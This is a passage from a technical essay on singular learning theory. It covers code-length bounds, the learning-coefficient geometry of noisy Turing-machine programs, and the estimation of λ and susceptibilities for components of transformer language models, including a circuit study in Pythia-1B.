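The total error in the log-probability of the data is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64. The probability that the sampler writes a given dataset is therefore within a factor of about 5.2 of Z, the normalising constant in Bayes' rule. Both the machine and the factor stay the same for every n. Keeping them fixed was the difficult part of the proof, because a different program for each n would need extra bits, and the number of those bits might grow with n.

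M is at least 2^(−ℓ) times the sampler's probability, where ℓ is the length of the code that describes the sampler. Combining this with Watanabe's formula gives

−log M(data) ≤ n·L_n(w0) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + O_p(1)

where w0 is an optimal parameter. The last term includes the length of the model's description. The result requires Watanabe's conditions. It also requires that observations come from a finite set, that every observation always has at least some minimum probability, and that the probabilities change with the weights at a bounded rate.

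### Why the bound does not make the two notions equal

An example from Troiani and Murfet shows how loose the bound can be. The model has two weights between 0 and 1 and a uniform prior, and each observation is a bit that equals 1 with probability (4 + w1 + w2)/16. This probability depends only on the sum of the weights, so λ = 1/2 and the bound on the code length is n·L_n(w0) + ½·log n plus a constant.

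If the true probability of a 1 is exactly 1/3, a short program can generate bits with this probability without any weights or prior, and M includes that program too. The code length is therefore at most n·L_n(w0) plus a constant, with no need for the ½·log n term, which is 4.6 at n = 10,000 and grows without limit. The same argument works whenever some finite program can compute the true distribution exactly.

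The bound can still be useful. If the true distribution comes from a network with a million weights, a program that lists them all precisely could be extremely long. A Bayesian sampler starts with only a description of the architecture and prior, and adds code length for precision in the weights as the data arrive. At moderate n, the sampler's code may well be shorter.

The constant also includes part of what Skalse found missing. It counts the bits needed to describe the parameter-function map and the prior, so a contrived model chosen to lower λ takes more bits to describe. These bits are negligible next to λ·log n when n is very large, but for small datasets they can be the larger part of the bound, and λ does not measure them.

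The λ in the bound is the smallest of the local values. For a two-unit tanh network that meets the conditions, this value would come from the duplicated arrangement. The bound concerns the probability of the data and does not give a separate code length for the silent-unit arrangement.

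## Programs as points in a continuous space: the argument of Murfet and Troiani

Computer programs are a better test case than the silent-unit and duplicated networks, which hardly differ enough to count as two algorithms. But a program's code is a string of symbols, and symbols don't change by small amounts, so a program has no neighbourhood whose posterior mass we could compare with another's. Murfet and Troiani create neighbourhoods by allowing a small probability that the computer misreads a symbol. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) had already used this idea to infer programs from examples of their inputs and outputs.

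### Turing machines and their codes

A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that sits over one square, and an internal state. Its program is a fixed table. At each step, the machine looks up the symbol under the head and the current state in this table to find which symbol to write, which state to enter and which move to make (Left, Right or Stay).

The running example in both papers is detectA, the problem of deciding whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. The machine starts in the state "reject" with its head over the first symbol, and its state when time runs out is its answer. This table solves the problem:

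| State | Symbol read | New state | Write | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reject | blank | reject | blank | Stay |
| accept | blank | accept | blank | Stay |
| reject | A | accept | A | Stay |
| accept | A | accept | A | Stay |
| reject | B | reject | B | Right |
| accept | B | accept | B | Stay |

The machine moves right over Bs, switches to "accept" at the first A and stops there. With three symbols and two states, each of the table's six rows can be filled in 18 ways, so there are 18⁶, or about 34 million, possible tables.

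A universal machine is a Turing machine that runs other machines, whose tables it reads from a tape. To simulate one step, the universal machine of Murfet and Troiani goes through the rows in order and compares each row's symbol and state with the current ones. If both match, it copies the row's three instructions to a scratch tape, overwriting anything an earlier row put there. After the last row, it carries out the instructions. If no row matched, the simulated machine stays as it was. (This machine is only "pseudo-universal", because it can run only machines with a given set of symbols and states. That is enough to compare any finite collection of machines.)

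### Noisy codes

We turn the tables into a continuous space by replacing each of the 18 entries with a probability distribution over its possible values. A distribution over three symbols has two free numbers, one over two states has one, and one over three moves has two, so each row has five and the whole table has 30. An ordinary program's probabilities are all zero or one, so it is a corner of this 30-dimensional space. Near that corner we can use coordinates w_1 to w_30, each the probability of one particular wrong value in one entry. They are all zero at the program itself, and none can be negative.

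The universal machine makes a new draw from an entry's distribution each time it uses the entry, and it does not store earlier draws. Whenever it uses the current symbol or state, it recomputes it from the start with new draws, so it can use different values for the current symbol at different rows of a single step.

When the machine above runs correctly for two steps on the input BA, the head moves right from B to A, and the machine then reads A and accepts. Suppose instead that the move in the row for B and "reject" is Stay with probability w. In the second step, the universal machine works out the current symbol separately for each of the six rows. If it draws Stay at the row for A and "reject", it computes the current symbol as B, so that row does not match. No other row matches either, and the answer stays at "reject". If it draws Stay at the row for B and "reject", that row matches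 too, and its "reject" overwrites the earlier "accept". A wrong draw at any other row does not affect the answer. The probability of a wrong answer is therefore 1 − (1 − w)², or about 2w when w is small.

Murfet and Troiani derive this rule from linear logic, which keeps track of how many times a proof uses each assumption. There, taking a derivative amounts to replacing one copy of an assumption and leaving the others alone. They add that the logic isn't strictly necessary, and that one can take the rule for the draws as given.

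The rule gives a probability p(y | x, w) for each output y after a fixed number of steps, and so a likelihood. One adjustment is needed because an ordinary program gives wrong answers a probability of exactly zero. Murfet and Troiani replace each output with a fair coin flip with some tiny probability, both in the model and in the true distribution. They credit the idea of treating both in the same way to Waring (2021), in *Geometric Perspectives on Program Synthesis and Semantics*, a thesis that develops methods for computing λ in this setting. If e(x, w) is the probability of a wrong answer on input x before the coin flips, the excess loss K near a correct program then stays within constant factors of

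H(w) = average of e(x, w)² over inputs x.

The adjustment is small, but without it K would be roughly proportional to e instead of e², and every correct program would have twice the λ.

### Error syndromes and influence functions

An error syndrome, a term from the theory of error-correcting codes, assigns to every use of every entry in a run either "no error" or a particular wrong value. The influence function g_i(x) is the number of error syndromes that contain a single error, of type i, and lead to a wrong answer on input x. In the example, the error of type i is Stay in place of Right, and g_i(BA) = 2.

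When all the error probabilities are small, runs with two or more errors are rare, so

e(x, w) ≈ g_1(x)·w_1 + g_2(x)·w_2 + … + g_d(x)·w_d

where d is the number of coordinates, here 30. Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives H to second order. The matrix of second derivatives of H, its Hessian, is therefore

½ · ∂²H/∂w_i∂w_j = E[g_i · g_j]

where E is the average over inputs. Murfet and Troiani prove a similar formula for every higher derivative, in terms of syndromes with several errors.

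A direction in the space of codes is flat to second order if the changes it makes to the sum above cancel on every input. This can happen when a single error in some entry never matters, so that entry's influence function is zero. It can also happen when the influence functions of several entries are linearly dependent, so changes in some can offset changes in others.

### The geometry of one machine

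For the machine in the table, Murfet and Troiani work out all 30 influence functions. They use two steps and six equally likely inputs, the strings of one or two letters. Twenty-four of the functions are zero. The other six are:

| Row | Error | A | B | AB | BA | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank, reject | new state accept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, reject | new state reject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
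| A, accept | new state reject | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, reject | new state accept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B, reject | move Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, reject | move Left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The influence function of the row for A and "reject" equals that of the wrong move Left and is half that of the wrong move Stay. Only four of the six functions are linearly independent, so H curves in only four of 30 directions.

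In each of the two extra flat directions, one change offsets another. In one direction, the probability of Stay rises by some amount while the probability of the wrong new state in the row for A and "reject" falls by twice as much. But at the program itself, that second probability is already zero, so it cannot fall. Murfet and Troiani point out that both directions lead outside the space of noisy codes, but they still find the trade-off informative about how the machine works.

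The same is true of offsets at any ordinary program. Influence functions are counts, which are never negative, so they can cancel only if some probability falls below zero. Ruling out negative probabilities raises λ. For example, let u be the probability of the wrong new state and v the probability of Stay, with everything else correct. Then H is proportional to (u + 2v)². If u and v could be negative, the region where (u + 2v)² < ε would be a long strip whose area shrinks as √ε, and λ would be 1/2. Because both are at least zero, the region is a triangle of area ε/4, and λ = 1. So each of the six errors in the table contributes 1/2 to λ, although the Hessian has rank four.

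### Error correction and separate control paths

Suppose a program still gives the right answer after any C or fewer errors. Then a wrong answer takes at least C + 1 errors, so e is at most of order C + 1 in the error probabilities and H is at most of order 2(C + 1). In their revision of September 2026, Murfet and Troiani use this to prove that

λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1))

where d now counts only the errors that the model allows. The restriction is necessary because no program can correct every single error. If the last step writes the wrong state, there is no later step to repair it. The theorem therefore fixes a list of allowed errors, sets the probability of all others to zero, and bounds λ on the smaller space that remains. For the machine above, we can allow the 24 errors that do no harm on their own. Then C = 1 and the bound is 24/4 = 6, compared with 12 for a regular model of that size.

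Whether the posterior favours programs with built-in error correction depends on how the correction works. An entry that does harm if the universal machine misreads it once contributes 1/2 to λ. If the program instead uses the entry three times and takes a majority vote, and nothing can go wrong in the vote, then harm requires two errors, H rises as w⁴, and the contribution falls to 1/4. But if the program stores three separate copies of the entry and votes among those, there are three error probabilities, and harm requires errors in two of the copies. The bound gives 3/4, which is also the exact value. The program with three copies tolerates errors better than the original but has a higher λ, because the data have to constrain more entries. Murfet and Troiani leave open whether adding error correction lowers λ, and say that the answer depends on the noise model.

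Their second general result concerns programs that sort inputs into two groups and handle each group with its own rows. An error in the rows for one group can't affect inputs in the other, so for two entries from different groups the product g_i·g_j is zero on every input. The Hessian then has a block of zeros, which Murfet and Troiani call the geometric signature of control flow. In the table of influence functions, for example, the row for A and "accept" matters only for inputs that begin with A, and the other five errors matter only for inputs that begin with B.

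This block of zeros does not affect λ inside the space of codes. If two errors matter on different inputs, H behaves like u² + v², and the region where H < ε is a quarter-disc of area 0.79·ε. If they matter on the same input, H behaves like (u + v)², and the region is a triangle of area 0.5·ε. In both cases λ = 1. Separate control paths therefore change the constant factor in the posterior mass but not the rate at which it shrinks.

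### The argument for structural Bayesianism

Murfet and Troiani conclude that Bayesian inference can favour programs that "not only predict well but predict properly". The argument has four premises:

1. To compare two programs as explanations of the data, we should compare the posterior mass of small neighbourhoods around their codes.
2. With enough data, the geometry of K near each code determines this comparison.
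3. Counts of harmful error syndromes determine the geometry.
4. These counts reflect the internal structure of the program.

It follows that the posterior can favour one program over another because of its internal structure, even if the two give the same answers.

The second premise is Watanabe's theorem, whose conditions hold because some program is exactly right. The third premise is the result about derivatives, up to the constant factors between H and K.

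The first premise is a choice about what counts as an explanation. Murfet and Troiani say that the explanations they ultimately care about are ordinary programs, but that any real execution of a program carries some risk of a read error, however small. Clift and colleagues similarly note that a program stored in physical memory corresponds to a stable state of, say, a magnet, while the exact arrangement of the magnet's parts constantly changes.

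This motivation is reasonable, but the statistical model goes further than it requires. The error rates of real hardware don't depend on which program is running, and engineers can measure them. In the model, every entry has its own error rate, the prior allows anything from 0 to 1, and the data gradually show that the rates are close to zero. Someone who was sure that the computer reads its code correctly would put all the prior probability on the 34 million corners. Two correct programs would then keep their prior odds however much data arrived, like the two regions of the Boolean network. The preference for one correct program over another therefore comes from uncertainty about read errors.

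The fourth premise is hard to test because, as Murfet and Troiani acknowledge, there is no general definition of a program's internal structure. They offer examples instead, such as error correction and control flow. An earlier theorem by Clift and colleagues links λ to the length of a program. In a model with N symbols and M states, they prove that

λ ≤ ½ · (M + N) · c

where c is the smallest product of symbols used and states used in any machine that solves the problem. The reason is that rows for unused symbols or states can contain anything. (Their proof assumes that K rises quadratically near a solution, which suits the model with coin flips better than the exact outputs in their own paper.) They add that λ contains more than length does, because it also depends on how the program uses each symbol and state.

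### Do the papers show two programs with unequal λ?

The conclusion needs at least one pair of programs that give the same answers but have different geometry. Murfet and Troiani compare two machines for detectA. The second, which Clift and colleagues found while sampling from the posterior, erases each symbol it reads and moves left instead of stopping when it finds an A. But the comparison covers only one of the 30 coordinates, the wrong new state in the row for A and "reject". In that coordinate both machines have the same influence function, (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), the same second derivative, 1/3, and the same λ, 1/2.

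Clift and colleagues don't provide a pair either. They estimate λ for a whole problem, not for a particular machine that solves it. For detectA, on strings of up to 7 to 10 letters, they get values between 3.2 and 8.1, where a regular model would have 15. For a harder problem, checking whether a string has as many As as Bs, they get values around 4, where a regular model would have 120. They describe the estimates as rough, but the values suggest that these models are highly singular.

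However, the rules of the universal machine are explicit enough to calculate λ for a whole program by hand. A combination of errors is harmful if it can lead to a wrong answer on some input. Near a correct program, e is, up to constant factors, a sum of products of error probabilities, with one product for each harmful combination. No product is negative, so the terms cannot cancel. λ is then half the smallest possible sum of numbers a_i ≥ 0, one for each error i, such that the numbers in every harmful combination add up to at least 1. An error that occurs twice in a combination counts twice towards that combination's total.

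To see why, let δ = √ε and take the box where each w_i is below δ^(a_i). Every harmful product is then below δ, so H is below a constant times ε. The box has volume δ raised to the sum of the a_i, or ε raised to half that sum. The box with the smallest sum shrinks most slowly and sets the exponent. Murfet and Troiani prove an equivalent upper bound on λ but do not evaluate it for a whole machine.

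Take the machine in the first table, again with two steps and the six short inputs. Six errors are harmful on their own, so each needs a 1. Murfet and Troiani also give an example of a harmful pair on the input A. The row for A and "reject" writes B instead of A, and the row for B and "accept" gives "reject". There is also a harmful combination of three errors:

- The row for A and "reject" writes a blank, in the draw for the row for blank and "accept".
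- The row for A and "reject" moves Left, in the draw for the row for A and "accept".
- The row for blank and "accept" gives "reject".

The pair and the triple share no errors with each other or with the first six, so the total is at least 8. A total of 8 is also enough, because the answer is right whatever other errors occur if the universal machine correctly reads all six new states and the move in the row for B and "reject". Those entries have eight possible errors between them, and giving each error a 1 covers every harmful combination, so λ = 4.

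Now consider a machine that switches between its two states every time it passes a B:

| State | Symbol read | New state | Write | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reject | blank | reject | blank | Stay |
| accept | blank | reject | blank | Stay |
| reject | A | accept | A | Stay |
| accept | A | accept | A | Stay |
| reject | B | accept | B | Right |
| accept | B | reject | B | Right |

It gives the right answer on all six inputs, and on longer inputs if it has one more step than the string has letters. Eight errors are harmful on their own. Three others, all in the row for A and "reject", are writing a blank, moving Left and giving "reject". Any two of these three are harmful together, including the same error twice. Each of the eight needs 1 and each of the three needs 1/2, so the total is 9.5 and λ is half of that, 4.75.

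The same calculation for two more machines gives:

| Machine | Errors harmful alone | Smallest total | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first A | 6 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Erases, and moves left at the first A | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Keeps moving right after the first A | 8 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Switches state at every B | 8 | 9.5 | 4.75 | 1 |

The erasing machine has multiplicity m = 2 because a one-parameter family of choices for the a_i gives the smallest total, while only one choice does for the other machines.

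So pairs with unequal λ exist, and Murfet and Troiani's conclusion is correct for their model. The posterior odds of the first machine against the one that switches states grow as n^(3/4), a factor of 1,000 at n = 10,000, before constants. The odds favor the first machine because a misread symbol does no harm by itself once the machine has found an A. The machine is then in the state "accept", and every row for that state leads to "accept". In the machine that switches states, two of the three rows for "accept" lead to "reject".

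But λ misses other differences that a programmer would consider important. Stopping at the first A and reading on are different procedures, with different running times on long strings, but they have the same λ and m here. The erasing machine's advantage over the first is only a factor of log n, which constants could easily outweigh. In these examples, λ measures how well a program tolerates a particular kind of read error, and it is debatable whether that amounts to predicting "properly".

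### Dependence on the universal machine

The order of the rows on the tape makes no difference to what a Turing machine does, but it can change λ. If the rows for blank come first, then those for B, then those for A, λ for the machine that switches states falls from 4.75 to 4.25. In the original order, a false match at the row for B and "accept" came after the correct match and overwrote it. In the new order the correct match comes last, so two of the errors that did harm alone now do harm only in pairs. The machine that stops at the first A still has λ = 4, so the odds between the two machines grow as n^(1/4) instead of n^(3/4).

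Murfet and Troiani acknowledge that a Turing machine has no geometry by itself, and that different universal machines will give different geometries. In their view, a program's internal structure is a property of its execution, and the universal machine determines how the program executes. Their encoding of the universal machine in linear logic is a further choice, and they don't claim it is the only natural one.

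Murfet and Troiani give the example of a universal machine that recognises part of a particular program, looks up the result in a built-in table and skips the computation. The machine never reads the code for the skipped part, so errors in that code don't affect the output, and the geometry doesn't reflect how that part works. An ordinary compiler does something similar on a small scale when it replaces a calculation with its known result.

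Unlike with Kolmogorov complexity, no theorem limits how much a change of universal machine can alter the geometry. Murfet and Troiani suggest that some aspects of the geometry might be stable across reasonable machines, but say it is unclear how such a theorem could be stated. Clift and colleagues see this dependence on the machine as an opportunity. Building subroutines into a universal machine, which amounts to creating a higher-level programming language, would change which programs have a low λ, so a designer could choose the language to make the desired programs easier to find.

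Another limitation is that the number of steps is fixed, and the values of λ above are for two steps. Two machines may both halt quickly when nothing goes wrong, but an error can make either of them run forever. Their geometry can therefore keep changing as the number of steps grows.

It is unclear how far the results carry over to other models. Murfet and Troiani argue that most ways of making programs continuous would connect the geometry to the program's structure only in that unused code creates flat directions. Their method makes a closer connection because a small change to a coordinate corresponds to one wrong value at one use of an entry during execution. They hypothesize that neural networks have a similar connection, since changing a weight is also a small, local change to a computation.

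However, the geometry of a network differs from that of an ordinary program in at least one respect. An ordinary program sits at a corner of the space of codes, where error probabilities can only rise, so no change can offset another. A network's weights can usually move both up and down from a correct setting, and the duplicated tanh network has a low λ because changes to one of its two units can offset changes to the other.

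## Reading an internal algorithm from the geometry of trained weights

We could work out λ by hand for small programs and for a network with four weights. Nobody can do this for a language model, so researchers estimate λ by making random changes to the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises.

### Estimating λ by sampling

Lau and colleagues proposed the standard estimator. Let w* be the trained weights and L_n the training loss. First, draw many settings w from the distribution

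p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²)

where ‖w − w*‖² is the sum of the squared changes to the weights. Then compute

λ estimate = nβ · (mean of L_n(w) over the draws − L_n(w*))

The distribution is a posterior with two modifications. The factor β, usually well below 1, weakens the influence of the data, a change statisticians call tempering. The term with γ is a Gaussian prior centred on the trained weights w*, which keeps the draws near them.

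The volume law explains why the formula gives λ. We ignore γ and sampling noise here and write t for the excess loss of a draw over w*. The volume of parameters with excess loss below t is proportional to t^λ, so before any data the density of t is proportional to t^(λ−1). The tempered posterior multiplies this density by exp(−nβ·t), which gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying the mean by nβ leaves λ. If the multiplicity m is above 1, the result is lower by about (m − 1)/log(nβ).

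Tempering reduces the effect of noise in the data because the noise grows only as the square root of n·K(w). Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, which raises the typical n·K(w) from about λ to about λ·log n, so the noise becomes a smaller fraction of the total. Researchers often choose other values of β because sampling then runs more smoothly. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) justifies this with a theorem of Watanabe's that allows any constant multiple of 1/log n.

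Exact sampling is infeasible for a large network, so Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights slightly to reduce the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards w* and adds Gaussian noise. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a variant that adapts the step size to each weight.

### What the settings do and how the estimate fails

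Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, work out what the estimator returns when the loss is exactly quadratic. If the loss has curvatures μ1, μ2, … in perpendicular directions, the estimate is

½ · [ nβμ1/(nβμ1 + γ) + nβμ2/(nβμ2 + γ) + … ]

A strongly curved direction adds about 1/2 to the estimate, a flat one adds nothing, and a weakly curved one adds less than 1/2. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, a curvature of 1 adds 0.4995, a curvature of 0.001 adds 0.25, and a curvature of 0.00001 adds 0.005. All three would add 1/2 to the true λ. The estimate is therefore a count of curved directions with a soft threshold set by nβ and γ.

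The sampler's settings matter too. Most of the entries below come from the advice that Lau and colleagues give.

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | The draws don't spread out fully, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors make the estimate too high, or the run breaks down |
| Number of steps | The estimate is too low | The run only wastes time |
| γ | The draws can drift to weights with a lower loss than w*, and the estimate can be negative | The pull towards w* drowns out the data |
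| nβ | The estimate misses weakly curved directions | The sampler has to take very small steps |

Lau and colleagues recommend running the sampler until the loss stops rising and counting only the draws after that point. If the loss is still rising, even slowly, the estimate may be much too low.

A volume exponent cannot be negative, but an estimate of it can be, because training rarely stops exactly at a minimum. Suppose the loss is (u − b)²/2, so that λ = 1/2, with the minimum at b = 0.2 and the trained weight at u = 0. With nβ = 100 and γ = 1, the estimator returns about −1.5, because almost every draw has a lower loss than the starting point.

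Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinear function between them. Aoyagi has derived the exact λ for these networks. The estimates were close to the exact values in randomly generated networks with about a thousand to 100 million weights, including when w* came from ordinary training. Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler separately for each range of sizes. Most other networks have no known exact value to tune against, and Lau and colleagues advise comparing estimates only between networks measured with the same settings.

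### One component at a time

A single value of λ for a whole network gives little information about how its parts are arranged. One can instead measure λ for the weights of one component while holding the other weights at their trained values.

We can find these values exactly for the two-unit tanh network, both in its silent-unit form, with outgoing weights 1 and 0, and in its duplicated form, with outgoing weights 1/2 and 1/2. If we vary one unit and hold the other fixed, the data constrain both weights of a working unit, which gives λ = 1, but only the outgoing weight of the silent unit, which gives λ = 1/2.

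| Network | First unit alone | Second unit alone | Both units together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent-unit | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Duplicated | 1 | 1 | 5/4 |

Unlike the total, the separate values reveal the idle unit. For the duplicated network, the separate values add up to 2, well above the joint value, because changes to one unit can offset changes to the other only when both can vary.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, applied this idea to a small transformer language model. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its attention heads, of which this network had eight in each of two layers, carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. Wang and colleagues first sorted the heads by where they attend and by the effect of deleting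 them. Induction heads, for example, look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. "Multigram" heads memorise common sequences of three or four tokens.

They then estimated λ for each head throughout training. A clustering algorithm given only these curves sorted the heads into the same types. In the second layer, heads with simple rules such as induction ended with a low λ, while multigram heads that had memorised more sequences had a higher λ.

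The two induction heads ended with nearly the same λ. But when Wang and colleagues computed λ using the loss on computer code instead of general text, one head had a clearly higher value. They predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. Deleting it most harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which was consistent with their prediction. This is good evidence that λ can point to a difference in function that researchers can then confirm by other means, and that heads with similar values on one dataset can still differ in function.

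Wang and colleagues trust only the order of their estimates, not the values. The theory assumes that w* is a minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training. They also say they could not have clustered the heads confidently from the final values alone.

### Reweighting the data

Measuring λ on code and on general text gives two separate estimates to compare. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, instead ask how a component would respond to a very small change in the mixture of training data. Let a fraction h of the data come from a new source, such as code. Let φ(w) be the rise in loss when only the component's weights change. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the posterior average of φ changes as h increases from zero, divided by nβ.

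Computing it requires no retraining. If ΔL(w) is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data, a small h multiplies the posterior density at w by about 1 − h·nβ·ΔL(w), before normalisation. Working out the effect on the average of φ gives

χ = −covariance of φ(w) and ΔL(w)

over the original posterior. Draws near the trained weights are therefore enough to estimate it.

The new source can even be a single token in its context. Baker and colleagues subtract each component's average over all tokens and interpret the sign of the difference. When it is negative, changes to the component that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less probable, as expected if the component helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the component makes the token less probable, perhaps by raising the probability of a different continuation.

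Baker and colleagues collected these values for every head in a transformer with 3 million weights, and the main patterns in the resulting table separated the induction heads from the multigram heads. A single pattern accounted for 99% of the variance in the second layer, so any finer distinctions there depend on the remaining 1%. The values correlated very little with the change in loss after deleting a head, so they contain information that deletion does not give, but this also makes them harder to interpret. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied the method to 780,000 tokens in a model with 14 million weights and found clusters that matched hundreds of patterns in the text, from the ends of sentences to mathematical notation.

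Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a network to predict how particles move and collide in a box. They made some states in the data slightly more probable according to a physical quantity, and tracked the susceptibility during training. It changed sign when the network learned to handle collisions. The sign change alone would not have shown which ability had appeared, but they could tell because they had chosen the physical quantity with collisions in mind. They also used susceptibilities to choose training data for another task.

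### A test against a known circuit

These methods would be more convincing if they agreed with an independent account of how a large network works. Ji, Wang and Sun tested for such agreement in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Its developers released 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each position separately, for a total of 144 components.

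The task was to complete strings of nested brackets such as ( [ ] ), where a closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed one. A well-known algorithm does this by keeping a stack of the open brackets and closing the top one. Pythia-1B is only moderately good at the task. With four types of bracket, its top prediction was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

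Ji and colleagues identified the circuit, the components that carry out the computation, without using any geometry. They deleted components, restored them one at a time, and traced which components pass information to which. They found 26 components in five stages, which encode the tokens, update the stack, read off the required type of bracket, convert it into a closing bracket and shape the final prediction. As a test, they took the components that write the stack and removed the part of their output that represents it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy at about 60%.

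To study the geometry, Ji and colleagues changed one component's weights at a time and measured the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions to the altered ones. The checkpoint is an exact minimum of this divergence by definition, which removes one cause of negative estimates. Their main measure was the divergence's average curvature over all directions, in units of the typical size of the weights. To measure each component's causal effect, they set its output to zero and computed the same divergence.

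Curvature and causal effect tended to change together between neighbouring checkpoints. The median partial rank correlation between their changes was 0.51, controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of the components, and a second set of inputs gave similar results. The median correlation between their levels was only 0.15.

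The 0.51 correlation between a component's curvature and its causal effect mostly reflects changes that the whole model went through at the same time. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's causal effect with the median effect across the whole model, the correlation was still 0.50. With the effect of another component chosen at random, it was 0.26. In 82% of cases, a component's curvature followed its own effect more closely than it followed the effect of a typical other component, so the measurement is partly specific to the component. The correlation was also nearly as high outside the circuit (0.49) as inside it (0.56).

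A component's curvature depends on the rest of the network as well as on its own weights. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models with some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from the next selected checkpoint. For 33 components, they attributed 44% of the change in curvature to later parts of the network, 35% to earlier parts and 21% to the component's own weights.

Two other measures were more specific:

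- **Sensitivity to output size.** This is the curvature when one scales the component's whole output up or down slightly. Its changes had a correlation of 0.97 with those in causal effect. That is impressive but not very surprising, because deleting a component is an extreme case of scaling its output down. Once Ji and colleagues allowed for this measure, the average curvature had almost no remaining association with causal effect.
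- **The number of constrained directions.** This is the soft count from the quadratic formula with a large nβ, so it is the closest of their measures to λ. Its changes had a correlation of 0.47 with those in causal effect outside the circuit, but only 0.09 inside it.

The second result is a problem for using λ to track how a circuit forms. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grew more important by having a stronger effect along directions that the data already constrained. A simple model shows why λ doesn't measure this change. If the output has mean s·θ and unit variance, and the trained value of θ is 1, then λ = 1/2 for every positive s. But setting θ to zero changes the predictions by a divergence of s²/2, which can be any positive number.

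The soft count also never leveled off. Even where it grew most slowly, each tenfold increase in the threshold setting raised it about fourfold, because the curvatures had no gap between large and small values. There was therefore no natural threshold at which to take the count as λ.

At the final checkpoint, the λ estimate ranked the 144 components much as deletion did, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. With a different prior on the size of the weight changes, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. The choice of coordinates and prior can therefore affect how well geometry and causal effect seem to agree, even with the same network and inputs.

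### How far the sampler moves the weights

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) should explore weight settings that compute nearly the same function. Ji and colleagues defined a region of such settings for Pythia-1B, where predictions diverge by at most 0.02 nats (units of log-probability) and accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, but the sampler moved outside it.

In the first set of runs, the typical weight moved by almost five times its original size. Varying all the weights of the final checkpoint raised the average loss on closing brackets from 1.4 to 10.6. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so the sampled networks had lost nearly everything the model had learned. Noise had accumulated over the run, and the data's pull toward lower loss was about 100,000 times weaker than the noise at each step.

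With the standard settings of a widely used software library, none of the 48 runs for each setting ended inside the region. With the smaller of the two step sizes, the sampler in effect trained the model further on the small batch of data, and most of the estimates were negative. A value of γ near 700,000 would hold the weights in place, but the draws would then reflect the Gaussian prior and hardly depend on the loss. Ji and colleagues therefore directly drew small random changes to the weights and discarded any that left the region.

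This criticism doesn't invalidate the check on deep linear networks. Their weights had a typical size of about 1, and in the largest networks Lau and colleagues took 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸. Noise alone would move each weight by about 0.03, or 3% of its size. The runs on Pythia-1B were also short, mostly 160 steps, and a more carefully tuned sampler might do better. Still, an estimate for a large language model means little without a report of how far the draws moved and how the predictions changed.

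During training, the faulty estimates rose as the distance to the last unmatched bracket became easier to read from the model's activations. None of the local measures did this. A long-range sampler may therefore detect something real about training, but it does not measure λ at the trained weights.

### What geometry added beyond curvature

Curvature is an old measure that takes relatively little compute, so singular learning theory is useful here only if it adds something to curvature. For single components, the theory added little inside the region where predictions stayed the same. When weights changed by about 2.5% of their typical size, curvature alone predicted the rise in loss to within 0.04%. Ji and colleagues also measured the fourth-order term, which describes how the loss departs from a parabola. This term followed a trend shared across the whole model and was slightly lower for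 components that mattered more. It mainly helped explain the long-range sampler's measurements.

Pairs of components gave a more useful result. Deleting two components together can do more or less harm than the sum of the harms from deleting each alone. Ji and colleagues measured how a small change in one component alters the network's response to a small change in the other. Over training, this measure correlated with the difference between joint and summed harm at about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for comparison pairs. The association is weak, but it replicated on three new sets of inputs, and the curvature of the pair does not explain it.

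Redundancy is one reason to study components in pairs and groups. The eight attention heads in Pythia-1B's first layer can partly replace one another, so deleting all of them does far more harm than the sum of the harms from deleting each one alone. Changes in the sum of the heads' curvatures correlated with changes in the sum of the single-deletion effects (0.71), but not with changes in the effect of deleting all eight together (0.03).

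### What equal and unequal values show

If two solutions in the same model have different exact values of λ, they really do differ, though the difference may be as trivial as the incoming weight of an idle tanh unit. A difference between estimates of λ is weaker evidence, because two solutions with the same λ can have different curvatures and so give different soft counts.

Equal values prove even less. An example from Ji and colleagues has two components with strengths a and b and the excess loss

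K = log cosh(a) + log cosh(b) + log cosh(κ·a·b)

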